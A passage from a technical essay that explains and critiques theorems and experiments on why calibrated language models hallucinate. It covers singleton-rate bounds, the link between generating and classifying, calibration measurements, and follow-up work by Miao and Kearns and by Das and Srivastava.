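
Steps 1 and 2 together lose at most twice the ratio on average. Kalai and Vempala use Markov's inequality to turn this average into a bound that holds with high probability. A quantity that is never negative has at most a 1/150 chance of reaching 150 times its average, so the loss is at most 300 times the ratio with probability at least 149/150. The total permitted failure probability is 1 per cent, which leaves 1/300 for the Good–Turing estimate. At that failure probability, the estimate's error is at most $6.2/\sqrt{n}$, which they round up to $7/\sqrt{n}$.

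### A calibrated model that does no worse

Kalai and Vempala show that the lower bound on how often calibrated models hallucinate cannot be raised much. They describe a program that is almost perfectly calibrated and hallucinates no more often than the monofact rate. The program memorises the facts in the training text. It then spreads a probability equal to the monofact rate evenly over all unseen factoids, and spreads the rest evenly over the memorised facts.

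After the ten sentences about birthdays, the program would give each of the four known birthdays a probability of 0.2 and divide the remaining 0.2 among all the other claims. With a million samples, its miscalibration is below 0.008, again with probability at least 99 per cent. It is a poor language model, since it mentions Einstein no more often than the people in the obituaries. It shows only that calibration by itself does not require a higher hallucination rate. Many calibrated models hallucinate much more often, and the one that gives every factoid the same probability does so almost all the time.

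### Adding prompts and "I don't know"

The 2024 theorem does not account for people asking models questions or for models declining to answer, both of which matter a great deal in practice. Kalai and colleagues added both in Theorem 2 of their 2025 preprint, which is Theorem 3 in the *Nature* version.

In the new set-up, prompts come from a fixed distribution, in which questions about famous people can be more common than others. Each prompt $c$ has a set of possible specific answers, and nature picks one of them as correct, uniformly at random and independently of every other prompt. This replaces the regularity assumption. The training text responds to $c$ with the correct answer with some probability $\alpha_c$ and otherwise with "I don't know". Both responses count as valid. Any algorithm that learns from $N$ training examples then satisfies

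$$\mathrm{err} \;\ge\; \mathrm{sr} - \frac{2}{\min_c |E_c|} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta$$

with probability at least 99 per cent, where

- $\mathrm{err}$ is the probability that the model's response to a random prompt is wrong;
- $\mathrm{sr}$ is the singleton rate, the number of prompts that the training text answers exactly once, divided by $N$ ("I don't know" is not an answer for this purpose);
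- $E_c$ is the set of wrong answers to prompt $c$, and $\min_c |E_c|$ is the size of the smallest such set;
- $N$ is the number of training examples, each a prompt with its response;
- $\delta$ is the miscalibration, which the theorem measures at a single threshold. One takes all the pairs of prompt and response in which the model gives the response a probability above $1/\min_c |E_c|$. The difference between the model's total probability for these pairs and their total probability in the training distribution is $\delta$.

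The proof uses the same reversal. As Kalai and colleagues explain in the supplement, the model's output can't depend on the correct answers to prompts that the training text never answered, so we can treat those answers as if they were chosen after training. On such prompts, the model's probabilities are no better than chance at separating valid responses from errors. Another theorem, which applies to errors of every kind, links this failure to false output.

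The second term contains a 2 because each prompt has two valid responses, and $35 + 6\ln N$ is $6\ln(300N)$ rounded up. For birthdays the second term is 2/364, about 0.005, whereas the corresponding term of the 2024 bound was 0.82, so the birthday example depends on the extension.

Adding plenty of "I don't know" to the training text lowers the singleton rate, because an abstention doesn't count as an answer. But a calibrated model learns to abstain only about as often as abstentions appear in the training text in comparable cases, and an obituary writer, who knows the date of birth, has no reason to abstain.

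This bound too has a nearly matching upper bound. Kalai and colleagues describe an efficient algorithm that memorises every answer in the training text. For a prompt that the text never answered, it abstains as often as the text would and otherwise picks an answer at random. It has $\delta = 0$ and, with probability at least 99 per cent,

$$\mathrm{err} \;\le\; \mathrm{sr} - \frac{\mathrm{sr}}{\max_c |E_c| + 1} + \frac{13}{\sqrt{N}}$$

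The subtracted fraction is the algorithm's luck, since one random birthday in 365 is right.

### Twenty per cent of birthdays

The best-known illustration of the theorem is that if 20 per cent of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, a base model should hallucinate on at least 20 per cent of birthday facts. In the *Nature* article, Kalai and colleagues derive this from a simplified formula with a "roughly at least" sign in place of the error terms. With the error terms restored, and with $\mathrm{sr} = 0.20$, 364 wrong dates, $\delta = 0$ and a million examples, the bound is

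$$0.20 - \frac{2}{364} - \frac{35 + 6\ln 10^6}{\sqrt{10^6}} = 0.20 - 0.0055 - 0.1179 \approx 0.077$$

or a little under 8 per cent. Larger samples bring it closer to 20.

| Training examples $N$ | Lower bound for any model with $\delta = 0$ | Upper bound for the memorising algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | below zero | 0.241 |
| 1 million | 0.077 | 0.212 |
| 10 million | 0.153 | 0.204 |
| 100 million | 0.180 | 0.201 |
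| 1 billion | 0.189 | 0.200 |

The lower bound is negative, and so uninformative, below about 330,000 examples. It never exceeds 0.1945, because the 2/364 term does not shrink as the sample grows. "At least 20 per cent" is therefore a fair rounding for hundreds of millions of examples but a poor one for a million. The low figure for a million examples probably reflects slack in the proof rather than a real advantage of small samples. $N$ is the number of examples about birthdays, not the number of words in the corpus, and it may be modest even when the corpus is very large.

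The phrase "20 per cent of birthday facts" is also easy to misread, because the singleton rate, like the monofact rate, is a share of training examples rather than of distinct facts. A text can therefore have a singleton rate of 0.20 when half or more of the distinct birthdays in it appear only once. The error rate likewise assumes that prompts come up as often as they do in the training text, so Einstein's birthday counts far more than a retired dentist's. Someone who asks only about obscure people will see a much higher error rate.

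### Facts and models outside the theorem

Systematic facts fall outside the theorem because a model can work them out. A model that has learned to compare numbers can tell that 572 is less than 120,523 even if nobody has ever written that down. Kalai and Vempala see no statistical reason for a model to hallucinate on such facts. Many real facts lie somewhere in between, such as what people with regular eating habits had for lunch. Facts also overlap. Anyone who had a sandwich at a certain restaurant last Tuesday, for example, has eaten there. Kalai and Vempala accept that such complications, or documents with several facts each, might reduce the minimum hallucination rate in the real world.

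For facts that the text repeats many times, the singleton rate is close to zero, and so is the theorem's lower bound, which is compatible with almost any error rate. Models rarely make mistakes about capital cities, as Kalai and colleagues note, but the theorem doesn't predict that success. Nor does it predict invented references to books and articles. Publications usually appear in several places, such as CVs, indexes and other papers, so probably few of them are singletons. Yet invented references are among the most notorious hallucinations, and in 2023 lawyers were fined $5,000 for submitting made-up court cases. Kalai and Vempala suggest that limited model capacity may cause these errors, which their theorem doesn't explain.

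The other exclusion is any model that is not calibrated. If the memorising algorithm from the previous theorem answers "I don't know" wherever it would have guessed at random, it makes no errors. But it then abstains on the roughly 20 per cent of prompts for which the language would supply a date that the sample lacks, so its $\delta$ is about 0.20, and the lower bound on its error rate drops to zero or below. For large samples, the theorem therefore sets a lower bound on the sum of the error rate and the miscalibration, and a model can meet that bound with either one. Pretraining favours errors over miscalibration, because a model with a large $\delta$ could lower its log loss by rescaling its probabilities.

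## Why generating valid text is at least as hard as recognising it

The proof of the singleton theorem relies on a more general result that covers errors of every kind. Kalai and colleagues observe that anyone who writes only valid sentences must in effect judge whether each sentence they could write is valid. Any language model can therefore serve as a classifier that separates valid texts from errors. Their theorem shows that if this classifier is often wrong and the model is calibrated, the model must often write errors, at roughly twice the classifier's error rate.

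### A quiz made of true text and random errors

Let $V$ be the set of valid texts and $E$ the set of plausible errors, both finite, and assume again that the training text contains no errors. The is-it-valid problem is to classify a given text as valid or erroneous. To choose each text, we toss a coin. On heads we draw a text from $p$, which is always valid, and on tails we pick an error from $E$ uniformly at random. Kalai and colleagues give "There are 2 D's in LADDER" and "I don't know Zdan's birthday" as examples of valid texts, and "There is 1 G in CAT" as an example of an error.

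Nobody has shown the base model any labelled errors, but its probabilities are enough to take the quiz. We accept a text as valid if $\hat p(x) > 1/|E|$ and reject it otherwise. The threshold is the probability each error would have if the model wrote nothing but errors, all equally often. Let $\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}}$ be the probability that this classifier gets a question wrong, and $\mathrm{err}$ the probability that the model, when it writes, produces an error. Then

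$$\mathrm{err} \;\ge\; 2\,\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

where $\delta$ is the miscalibration from the singleton theorem, the gap between the model's total probability for the accepted texts and their total probability under $p$. When the model answers prompts, $|V|$ becomes the largest number of valid responses to any prompt and $|E|$ the smallest number of wrong ones.

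For birthdays, $|V|/|E|$ is 2/364, or about 0.005. If the classifier gets 15 per cent of the questions wrong and $\delta$ is 0.02, the bound is

$$2 \times 0.15 - 0.005 - 0.02 \approx 0.27$$

so at least 27 per cent of the model's responses are wrong. We can also read the inequality in the other direction. If a model with the same $\delta$ gave wrong birthdays only 1 per cent of the time, its classifier would get at most (0.01 + 0.005 + 0.02)/2 of the questions wrong, or about 1.8 per cent. A calibrated model that rarely errs therefore comes with a good classifier, which is the sense in which generating is at least as hard as recognising.

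### The proof

The classifier can make two kinds of mistake: it can accept an error or reject a valid text.

Each error comes up in the quiz with probability $1/(2|E|)$. If the classifier accepts an error, the model gives it a probability above $1/|E|$, so the model writes accepted errors at least twice as often as they come up in the quiz.

Let $B$ be the set of texts that the classifier rejects, and let $p(B)$ be their total probability in the training distribution. Since $p$ gives probability only to valid texts, and half the quiz comes from $p$, rejected valid texts make up $p(B)/2$ of the quiz. The model gives $B$ a total probability of at least $p(B) - \delta$. At most $|V|$ of the texts in $B$ are valid, and the model gives each of these a probability of at most $1/|E|$ because the classifier rejected it, so at least $p(B) - \delta - |V|/|E|$ falls on errors.

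Adding the two amounts gives the theorem. The proof doesn't refer to words, neural networks or training, so the inequality holds for any model. It still holds if the model can write gibberish, as long as gibberish counts as an error and never appears in the quiz.

Suppose the training text always answers with the date, and a model that was not trained on a certain person's birthday gives each of the 365 dates probability 1/365. This is just below the threshold of 1/364, so the classifier rejects everything. It therefore identifies every error correctly but misclassifies every valid text, which makes $\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}}$ one half. With $\delta = 0$, the bound is 1 − 2/364, or 99.5 per cent, and the model's actual error rate is 364/365, or 99.7 per cent.

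The other model always writes "I don't know". Its classifier accepts only that response and rejects the correct date, so $\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}}$ is again one half, yet the model never errs. In a 2025 talk, Vempala, a co-author of the paper, summarised the theorem as "if you can't distinguish valid from invalid, you will hallucinate", then added that this can't be true as it stands because of the model that always abstains. The theorem still holds because that model has $\delta = 1$, which makes the bound negative.

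### Why a classifier fails

Learning theorists have spent decades studying why classifiers fail. If $\delta$ is small, the inequality implies that each of these causes also produces false output. It is also consistent with base models spelling well. A classifier can easily learn to reject "Greatings. How kan eye help?", so the inequality gives no reason to expect many such errors.

Birthdays follow no pattern, so no classifier can beat a coin toss at judging birthdays it wasn't trained on. Suppose a classifier accepts $k$ of the 365 dates for a person who isn't in the training text. It rejects the true date with probability $1 - k/365$ and accepts a random wrong date with probability $k/365$. The quiz weights the two kinds of mistake equally, so the expected error rate is one half whatever $k$ is. The singleton theorem follows, because the singleton rate estimates how often these unseen birthdays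 come up. In learning theory, a high Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension indicates that a learner may need a very large number of examples in the worst case. Arbitrary facts have a high dimension because knowing one person's birthday doesn't help predict another's.

**A model too weak for the pattern.** Sometimes a pattern exists, but no model in the family can represent it. Let $\mathrm{opt}$ be the lowest error rate on the quiz that any model in the family can achieve, at any threshold. Every model in the family then satisfies the inequality with $\mathrm{opt}$ in place of $\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}}$. For multiple-choice questions with $C$ options, exactly one of them right and no option to abstain, Kalai and colleagues prove a cleaner bound:

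$$\mathrm{err} \;\ge\; 2\left(1 - \frac{1}{C}\right)\mathrm{opt}$$

This version has no $\delta$, so calibration doesn't matter. The proof picks the threshold at random between 0 and 1, so the classifier accepts each response with the probability the model gives it. Averaged over thresholds, the classifier rejects the right answer with probability $\mathrm{err}$ and accepts a random wrong one with probability at most $\mathrm{err}/(C-1)$. The average of these two error rates is at most $\mathrm{err} \cdot C/(2(C-1))$, and at least one threshold must do at least as well as the average.

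Their example is the trigram model. The prompts are "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of", and the possible continuations are "her mind" and "his mind". A trigram model predicts each word from only the previous two, and both prompts end in "out of". It therefore can't distinguish valid pairs from invalid ones, so $\mathrm{opt}$ is 1/2. With $C = 2$, the bound is $2 \times \tfrac12 \times \tfrac12 = \tfrac12$. If the model writes "her mind" with probability $q$ after either prompt, it is wrong with probability $1-q$ after the first and $q$ after the second, which averages to one half and matches the bound.

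More training text wouldn't help this model, but a longer context would. The context would have to extend back eight words to include "She". With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are $10^{32}$ possible sequences of that length, far more than any corpus could cover, so counting longer sequences isn't practical. The *Nature* version calls the trigram model's mistakes hallucinations, although "He was out of her mind" is closer to a grammatical error than a fabrication.

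In a more recent case, DeepSeek-V3 repeatedly miscounted the Ds in DEEPSEEK. Kalai and colleagues report that Meta AI and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did about as badly in May 2025, with some answers as high as 6 and 7. DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to write out its reasoning before it answers, counted reliably by spelling the word out and checking each letter in turn. Part of the difficulty is that these models receive text as tokens, such as D/EEP/SEE/K, rather than as letters. But R1 reads tokens too, so tokens can't be the whole explanation. Writing the letters out makes them easy for the model to count.

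Kalai and colleagues infer that R1 is the better model for this task, assuming the two models had similar training data. This is plausible, but the comparison isn't a clean test of the theorem. All of these systems had been through post-training, so $\delta$ may not have been small, and nobody measured their error on the quiz.

The *Nature* version also suggests that weak models cause invented references, because a database filled from the training text would store publication titles more reliably than a neural network does. This remains a conjecture, since calculating $\mathrm{opt}$ for a large network would mean searching over every setting of its parameters.

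*Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* (Guo and Li, 2026) gives a more precise account of one such weakness, limited memory. Guo and Li assume a closed world, where any claim the model hasn't read counts as false, so a model that remembered everything it read would make no mistakes. A model with too little memory, however, has to accept some false claims or reject some facts. They prove that this holds for any classifier that applies a threshold to a score, including one that uses a language model's probabilities. Moving the threshold reduces one kind of mistake but increases the other.

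**A problem too hard to compute.** Suppose the prompts ask for the decryption of coded messages, and the training text comes from people who have the key, so its answers are always right. If the code is secure, no efficient program without the key can distinguish a correct decryption from a random one much better than chance. Let $\beta$ measure how much better, so that the classifier is wrong at least $(1-\beta)/2$ of the time, and let $|M|$ be the number of possible messages. The error rate is then at least

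$$1 - \beta - \frac{2}{|M| - 1} - \delta$$

With a million possible messages, $\beta = 0.01$ and $\delta = 0$, at least 99 per cent of the decryptions are wrong. "I don't know" would have been a valid response to every prompt, but it never appears in the training text. Unlike birthdays, the decryptions follow a rule, but the model can't find it in any reasonable amount of time.

**Prompts unlike the training text.** Kalai and colleagues give the example "What's heavier, a pound of feathers or a pound of lead?", which some models get wrong. This question may be rare in training text, while questions about whether lead is heavier than feathers may be common. This cause is less firmly established than the others because the theorem assumes that prompts come from the same distribution in training and in use. Kalai and colleagues reasonably expect more errors when that assumption fails, but they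 don't prove it.

### What the quiz can miss

The quiz uses random errors, which can be much easier to reject than the ones a model is likely to write. Suppose the training text always gives a certain person's birthday correctly, but the model gives the correct date half the time and her namesake's birthday the other half. Its error rate is 50 per cent. The classifier accepts both dates and rejects the other 363, so it accepts only one of the 364 wrong dates, and $\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}}$ is about 0.0014. The bound is therefore below zero, even though $\delta$ is zero and half the model's answers are wrong.

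The example is consistent with the theorem, which sets only a minimum on generation errors. A calibrated model that classifies poorly must also generate poorly, but a model that classifies random errors well may still generate poorly. The theorem is therefore most informative about errors spread over many alternatives, such as guesses about an unknown birthday, and its bound may not reflect a confusion between two people at all.

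Counting only the namesake's birthday as an error doesn't fix this, because $|E|$ is then 1, the term $|V|/|E|$ is at least 1, and the bound can't rise above zero. The same thing happens with any true-or-false question. If the model has to choose between the two dates, the multiple-choice version of the bound applies. Every threshold then gives an error of one half on the quiz, so the bound is 50 per cent, which is the true error rate. With four options and a model that guesses at random, the general bound is 67 per cent and the multiple-choice bound is 75 per cent, which is again the true rate. Neither approach covers questions that have few wrong answers but allow "I don't know".

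A mixture of prompts can also make the general bound useless, because the bound's middle term divides the largest number of valid responses to any prompt by the smallest number of wrong ones. If some prompts ask for a birthday and others ask for a prime number below 10,000, of which there are 1,229, the middle term is 1,230/364, or about 3.4. Applying the theorem to each kind of prompt separately avoids this, but then $\delta$ has to be small for each kind and not just overall.

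In *Discussion of Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a set of slides for a meeting at Stanford, Haupt (2025) accepts that $\delta$ and $|V|/|E|$ are small but is less sure that classification is hard, which he treats as mostly an empirical question. Classification has been proved hard for birthdays missing from the training text, and its difficulty for secure codes follows from the definition of security. Nobody has shown this difficulty for most of what people ask a chatbot, so Haupt's doubt seems justified. Measuring it directly would require a list of all the plausible errors, both to draw random errors and to set the threshold, and no such list exists for ordinary text.

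The quiz tests a classifier that uses only the probability of a text. No classifier can identify an unknown birthday, but when the errors come from a weak model, the theorem shows only that thresholds on probabilities from that model family fail. A separate classifier, or the same network when asked whether a statement is true, might still recognise errors that the model writes.

In a blog post, Russ Abbott argues that OpenAI's summary of the paper confuses generating fluent language with generating valid statements. This confusion doesn't affect the theorem, which assumes error-free training text, because a perfect imitation of such text would be both fluent and true. Abbott's distinction is fair for real training text, which contains errors.

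The theorem's assumptions about errors are very weak. $E$ can be any set of texts with zero probability under the training distribution, and Kalai and colleagues regard this generality as a way to avoid disputes over how to define hallucination. But the inequality would still hold if we put every sentence that never occurs in the language into $E$, including the true ones. A model that wrote new and correct sentences would then have a high error rate. The theorem therefore can't distinguish fabrication from useful novelty unless someone has first drawn the line between $V$ and $E$.

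For some subjects, no choice of what Liu and colleagues call the reference world divides texts into valid ones ($V$) and errors ($E$) in a way that fits the theorem. Ordinary text contains both Sherlock Holmes's address and the statement that he never existed, and one of the two is an error whether the reference is the real world or Conan Doyle's stories. The division also treats a long biography with one wrong date the same as one that is false throughout. Some mistakes depend on what the user meant, so no division of texts into $V$ and $E$ can mark them as errors. For example, if a user asks about phones and means land lines, an accurate answer about mobile phones is wrong for that user.

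## Whether a model must be calibrated, and what follows if it is not

The singleton bound and the is-it-valid bound both subtract the miscalibration $\delta$, so they don't constrain a model with a large enough $\delta$, and neither theorem rules out such a model. The claim that base models have a small $\delta$ depends on an argument about the training objective and on measurements of a slightly different quantity in finished models.

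### The slope of the loss

Let $A$ be the set of texts to which the model gives a probability above the threshold $1/|E|$, so that $\delta = |\hat p(A) - p(A)|$. Kalai and colleagues consider what happens to the log loss if we multiply the probability of every text in $A$ by a factor $s$. The probabilities then add up to $1 + (s-1)\hat p(A)$, and we divide them all by this total. The loss becomes

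$$\mathcal{L}(\hat p_s) = \mathcal{L}(\hat p) - p(A)\ln s + \ln\bigl(1 + (s-1)\,\hat p(A)\bigr)$$

and its slope at $s = 1$, where nothing has changed yet, is

$$\left.\frac{d}{ds}\,\mathcal{L}(\hat p_s)\right|_{s=1} = \hat p(A) - p(A)$$

The size of this slope is $\delta$. If $\delta$ is not zero, a slightly larger or smaller $s$ lowers the loss, so a model at a minimum of the loss has $\delta = 0$.

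Suppose a cautious model that states birthdays gives 99 per cent of its probability to sentences it has memorised, though these make up only 80 per cent of birthday sentences in the language. It spreads the other 1 per cent over all possible birthdays of people absent from its training data. Here $\delta$ is 0.19, and the slope is positive, so a smaller $s$ lowers the loss. The loss is lowest when $s$ is about 0.04, which brings $\hat p(A)$ down to 0.8 and reduces the loss by 0.43 per sentence. But the probability taken from the memorised sentences goes to the others, and 364 in 365 of those are false. The change therefore raises the error rate from 1 per cent to 20 per cent while improving the loss, which is the only measure that pretraining uses.

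The argument has two gaps. First, it concerns the loss on the language as a whole, but training lowers the loss on a sample. A model that reproduces its training sentences in their observed proportions has a slope of zero on that sample, yet its true $\delta$ is the missing mass. The argument therefore applies only to models that fit new text about as well as they fit the training text. Second, the model family must be able to make the adjustment. This is not trivial, because a language model writes word by word and would have to adjust its first word according to the probability of a text it hasn't finished.

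The condition $\delta = 0$ is very weak. For a weather forecaster, it would mean that on the days when she gives a chance of rain above one fixed number, her average forecast matches the frequency of rain. Dawid's definition requires a match for every number she uses. Even the uniform distribution over all plausible texts has $\delta = 0$, because it gives no text a probability above the threshold, so both totals are zero. The weak condition makes the theorems stronger, because they apply even to models with very little calibration. In principle, an auditor could estimate $\delta$ by sampling texts from the language and from the model and comparing the shares above the threshold. But for ordinary text nobody knows $|E|$, and published measurements use other definitions of calibration.

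### Measurements before and after further training

In 2023, OpenAI published the best-known measurement, histograms of GPT-4's calibration on multiple-choice questions. Before reinforcement learning, the probability the model gave to an option was close to how often such options were right, but afterwards the match was much worse. Kalai and Vempala reprint the histograms as consistent with their theory, but caution that calibration on a multiple-choice test differs from the generative calibration in their theorem. On such a test, the whole answer is a single letter, and "I don't know" is not among the choices.

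*Mapping from Meaning* (2025) later tested calibration on free text by comparing the base and chat versions of Llama 2 on paraphrased questions. Varying the wording did not substantially improve the base model's calibration, which suggests that it was already well calibrated on each paraphrase. The chat version's answers depended more on how the question was worded.

The broadest test is by Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*. They asked a model each question 50 times and grouped the responses by meaning, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" counted as the same answer. The share of responses in the largest group is the model's confidence. If the model is calibrated, then among questions where its confidence is 70 per cent, its most common answer is right 70 per cent of the time. They ran more than 650 such evaluations on models from the Qwen,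 Gemini, Mistral and Llama families, using two sets of mathematics problems and two sets of factual questions.

Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered directly, whether in a word or a sentence. This was true even of models with fewer than a billion parameters, and calibration did not improve with accuracy. Many of the post-trained models were miscalibrated, and most of these were overconfident.

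Nakkiran and colleagues tested three versions of the same 7-billion-parameter Mistral model: the base model, a version after supervised fine-tuning, and a version after supervised fine-tuning and DPO. The DPO version was significantly miscalibrated, while the other two were better calibrated. Since supervised fine-tuning is still likelihood training, the change of objective appears to harm calibration more than further training alone. However, the comparison covers only one family of small models.

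Nakkiran and colleagues also generalise the slope argument. They prove that a model is calibrated over meanings exactly when it cannot lower its loss by multiplying the probability of every wording of its most probable answer by a factor. This factor works like $s$ above, except that it may depend on the model's confidence. If a model is right on only 60 per cent of the questions on which its confidence is 70 per cent, it could lower its loss by making its most probable answers to those questions less likely.

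They assume that pretraining finds such improvements when they are easy for the network to learn, but do not prove that it finds all of them. They argue that an improvement is easy to learn when the model can predict, before it writes the first word, how its own answers will be distributed. Mathematics problems provide a test, because a model that writes out its reasoning usually can't predict its answers in advance. Base models that were well calibrated when they answered such problems immediately became underconfident when they reasoned first. On grade-school problems, the most common answer was nearly always right but made up only a weak plurality of the 50 responses.

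A model can be well calibrated over meanings and still make many errors. If a base model's most common answer to each of a set of obscure questions appears in 20 per cent of its responses, and is right for 20 per cent of the questions, the model is calibrated. But at least 80 per cent of its responses are wrong, because when the correct answer is a different one, it also appears in at most 20 per cent of responses.

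There is little public evidence about the calibration of the newest models. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, reviewed the technical reports of nine model families, including those for GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. All nine give results on dozens of benchmarks but none on calibration. They describe their review as an illustration and say they may have missed isolated cases.

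### Miscalibration permits truthfulness but does not produce it

Kalai and colleagues counter the claim that hallucination is inevitable with the example of a database connected to a calculator, which is an extreme case of miscalibration. Suppose the answers this system can give make up 1 per cent of the responses in ordinary text, and "I don't know" never appears in it. The system puts all its probability on those answers and "I don't know", which together have a probability of 0.01 in the text, so its $\delta$ is 0.99. Its log loss is also infinite, because it gives zero probability to almost everything people write, so no amount of pretraining would produce it. Kalai and colleagues conclude that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models.

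That conclusion concerns what is possible, but a badly miscalibrated model can also fabricate constantly. For example, a model whose training data contained nothing about certain people might give 1 January, with certainty, as the birthday of each. About one in 365 of these answers would be right. The model puts all its probability on pairs of person and date that have a probability of about 1/365 in the language, so $\delta$ is nearly 1 and the lower bound on errors disappears, even though almost all the answers are wrong. The overconfident models that Nakkiran and colleagues measured may be closer to this model than to the database, since overconfidence means putting too much probability on the top answer, whether or not it is right.

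### Injecting miscalibration on purpose

In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025), Miao and Kearns varied both the monofact rate and the miscalibration to measure the effect on hallucination. Their simplest models were bigram models, which predict each word or entry from the one before. The training statements were lists of six entries from a film database: actor, co-star, film, director, genre and year. Miao and Kearns repeated each true statement a random number of times, using a Pareto distribution, which makes a few statements very common and most rare. They changed the monofact rate by changing the distribution's shape. They then drew 10,000 training statements from the result and had the model generate 10,000 statements. A generated statement counted as a hallucination if it was not among the true ones.

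As the monofact rate rose from 0 to 100 per cent, the hallucination rate rose roughly linearly from about 0 to about 50 per cent. At a monofact rate of 100 per cent, a hallucination rate of about 50 per cent is consistent with the theorem only if miscalibration accounts for most of the gap between the two rates. Measured miscalibration did rise with the monofact rate.

The result agrees with the theorem but doesn't isolate its mechanism. A bigram model can join the first half of one true statement to the second half of another, and a sample with more distinct statements gives it more chances to do so. Miao and Kearns acknowledge that models that use more of the preceding text hallucinated less, though they found the same pattern among the three quantities in those models.

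They then left the monofact rate alone and increased the miscalibration by "selective upweighting". They took a random subset of the training statements and added one to the model's count of each pair of neighbouring entries in them. This made the model overconfident about those statements, much as a factor $s$ above 1 would. In training samples of 5,000 statements, upweighting 312 (about 6 per cent) halved the hallucination rate in some cases. Upweighting all 5,000 had no effect, because doubling every count leaves the probabilities the same.

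The experiments on neural networks used 10,000 synthetic biographies, each with a name, birth date, hometown, college, degree subject, job and employer. Miao and Kearns fine-tuned two sizes of T5 and two of GPT-2, small models from around 2019, with the usual cross-entropy loss. They measured hallucination in free writing and how often a model gave the wrong completion for a prompt such as "[Name]'s birthday is".

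Miao and Kearns trained the smaller T5 at a monofact rate of 28 per cent and repeated 5 per cent of the biographies ten times in the last third of training. Miscalibration rose and hallucination fell by about 40 per cent. They report no loss of accuracy, which is true compared with the model just before the repetition began, but the model trained without repetition kept improving at prompted recall while the upweighted one levelled off.

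The timing also mattered, and in opposite ways for the two architectures.

| Model | Extra repetition late in training | Extra repetition early in training | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| T5, both sizes | less hallucination | little change | little change |
| GPT-2, both sizes | more hallucination | less hallucination (8–10%) | little change |

The 40 per cent figure comes from T5, which has separate networks for processing input and generating output. Most current chatbots are built like GPT-2, where upweighting reduced hallucination by 8 to 10 per cent at best and increased it when timed wrongly. On this evidence, I would not expect upweighting to reduce hallucination much in a modern model. The results do support the narrower point that a trained model's hallucination rate can fall while its monofact rate stays fixed.

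One drawback of the method, which Miao and Kearns discuss, is that a model that has seen some biographies ten times as often may mention those people unprompted. It fabricates less partly because it generates more text about the people in the repeated biographies. Miao and Kearns upweighted examples at random. They suggest, but didn't test, that repeating only the monofacts might work better, since the model has already learned the common facts well.

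Miao and Kearns also offer a bound that doesn't require knowing the true distribution. It replaces the miscalibration with $\sqrt{D/2}$, where $D$ is the KL divergence between the training sample and the model after grouping statements by the probability the model assigns them. This version seems to need a sample that the model was not trained on. A model that reproduces its training text in the observed proportions has $D = 0$ and never fabricates, but the bound would imply that it fabricates at about the monofact rate. The experiments don't depend on this bound, because Miao and Kearns knew the true distribution and calculated miscalibration from it directly.

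### A bound without calibration

If miscalibrated models can hallucinate too, a theorem that assumes calibration leaves out many models that hallucinate. *Innovation* (Das and Srivastava, 2026) replaces calibration with the simpler condition that a model "innovates", meaning that it gives some probability to statements not in its training text. The model's innovation rate is the total probability it gives to those statements.

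Das and Srivastava keep Kalai and Vempala's idealised world, with at most $K$ facts among a much larger number of possible statements, but need only half of the regularity assumption. They still require all unseen statements to be equally likely to be true, but drop the requirement that they be expected to appear equally often.

Let $U$ be the set of statements absent from the training text, $g(U)$ the innovation rate, and $g(H)$ the hallucination rate. A model that hallucinates must innovate, because everything in the training text is true. Conversely, a model that innovates probably hallucinates if facts are rare among unseen statements. At most $K$ of the $|U|$ unseen statements are true, and each is equally likely to be, so each is true with probability at most $K/|U|$. Therefore, if $g(U) > 0$, then $g(H) > 0$ with probability at least $1 - K/|U|$.

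The same reasoning gives a rate. On average, at most a share $K/|U|$ of the model's new output is true, and Markov's inequality turns this into a bound. For any failure probability $\eta$ between $K/|U|$ and 1,

$$g(H) \;\ge\; g(U)\left(1 - \frac{K}{\eta\,|U|}\right)$$

with probability at least $1-\eta$. If there are 100,000 unseen lunches for every true one and $\eta$ is 1 per cent, then at least 99.9 per cent of the model's new reports of lunches are false. The size of the training text doesn't appear. Without the assumption that Das and Srivastava drop, Kalai and Vempala have only a bound whose error term grows with the number of documents. With a million posts about lunch, that term would be about 1,000, and the bound would be useless.

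Das and Srivastava prove another bound that holds with probability at least $1 - K/|U|$, where the one above gives nothing:

$$g(H) \;\ge\; \frac{g(U)}{K+1}$$

If no single statement makes up more than $1/(K+1)$ of the model's new output, then $K$ facts can make up at most $K/(K+1)$ of it, and at least $1/(K+1)$ is false. If one statement makes up more than $1/(K+1)$, that statement is almost certainly false. The bound is very low when there are many facts. With a million facts, it guarantees only that about one in a million of the new statements is false.

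Calibration comes back in when they connect innovation to the missing mass $p(U)$. They show that

$$g(U) \;\ge\; \frac{p(U)}{K+1} - \text{miscalibration}$$

so a perfectly calibrated model must innovate whenever the sample has missed anything. But with a million facts, half of the probability missing and no miscalibration, the guaranteed innovation rate is one in two million. Das and Srivastava have therefore strengthened the claim that some hallucination must exist. For how much a calibrated model must produce, Kalai and Vempala's bound is still the informative one where its extra assumption holds.

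I find the link from innovation to hallucination more useful, because it covers the model that answers "1 January" to every question. That model isn't calibrated, but its claims about unknown people are new, so the bound applies to it. A model that only repeats its training text, including any "I don't know", has an innovation rate of zero.

However, the assumption that new statements all look equally plausible is very restrictive. The calculator in Kalai and colleagues' counterexample correctly answers sums that nobody has written down. It innovates without hallucinating because sums follow a rule. The framework also defines a fact as something that the source of the training text might contain. If the source is Wikipedia, a true sentence that never appears there counts as a hallucination.

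Das and Srivastava's experiments don't resolve this. They first repeated Miao and Kearns's set-up with lists of biographical facts, and every new list their models produced was false. Models that predicted each word from at least the three before it rarely produced anything new. They then trained simple word-counting models on 2,350 customer reviews. Human and machine judges decided whether each generated text could be a review, and the share they rejected closely tracked the innovation rate. But this is a test for gibberish, so a fluent review of a restaurant that doesn't exist would pass.

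### Calibrated output and calibrated confidence

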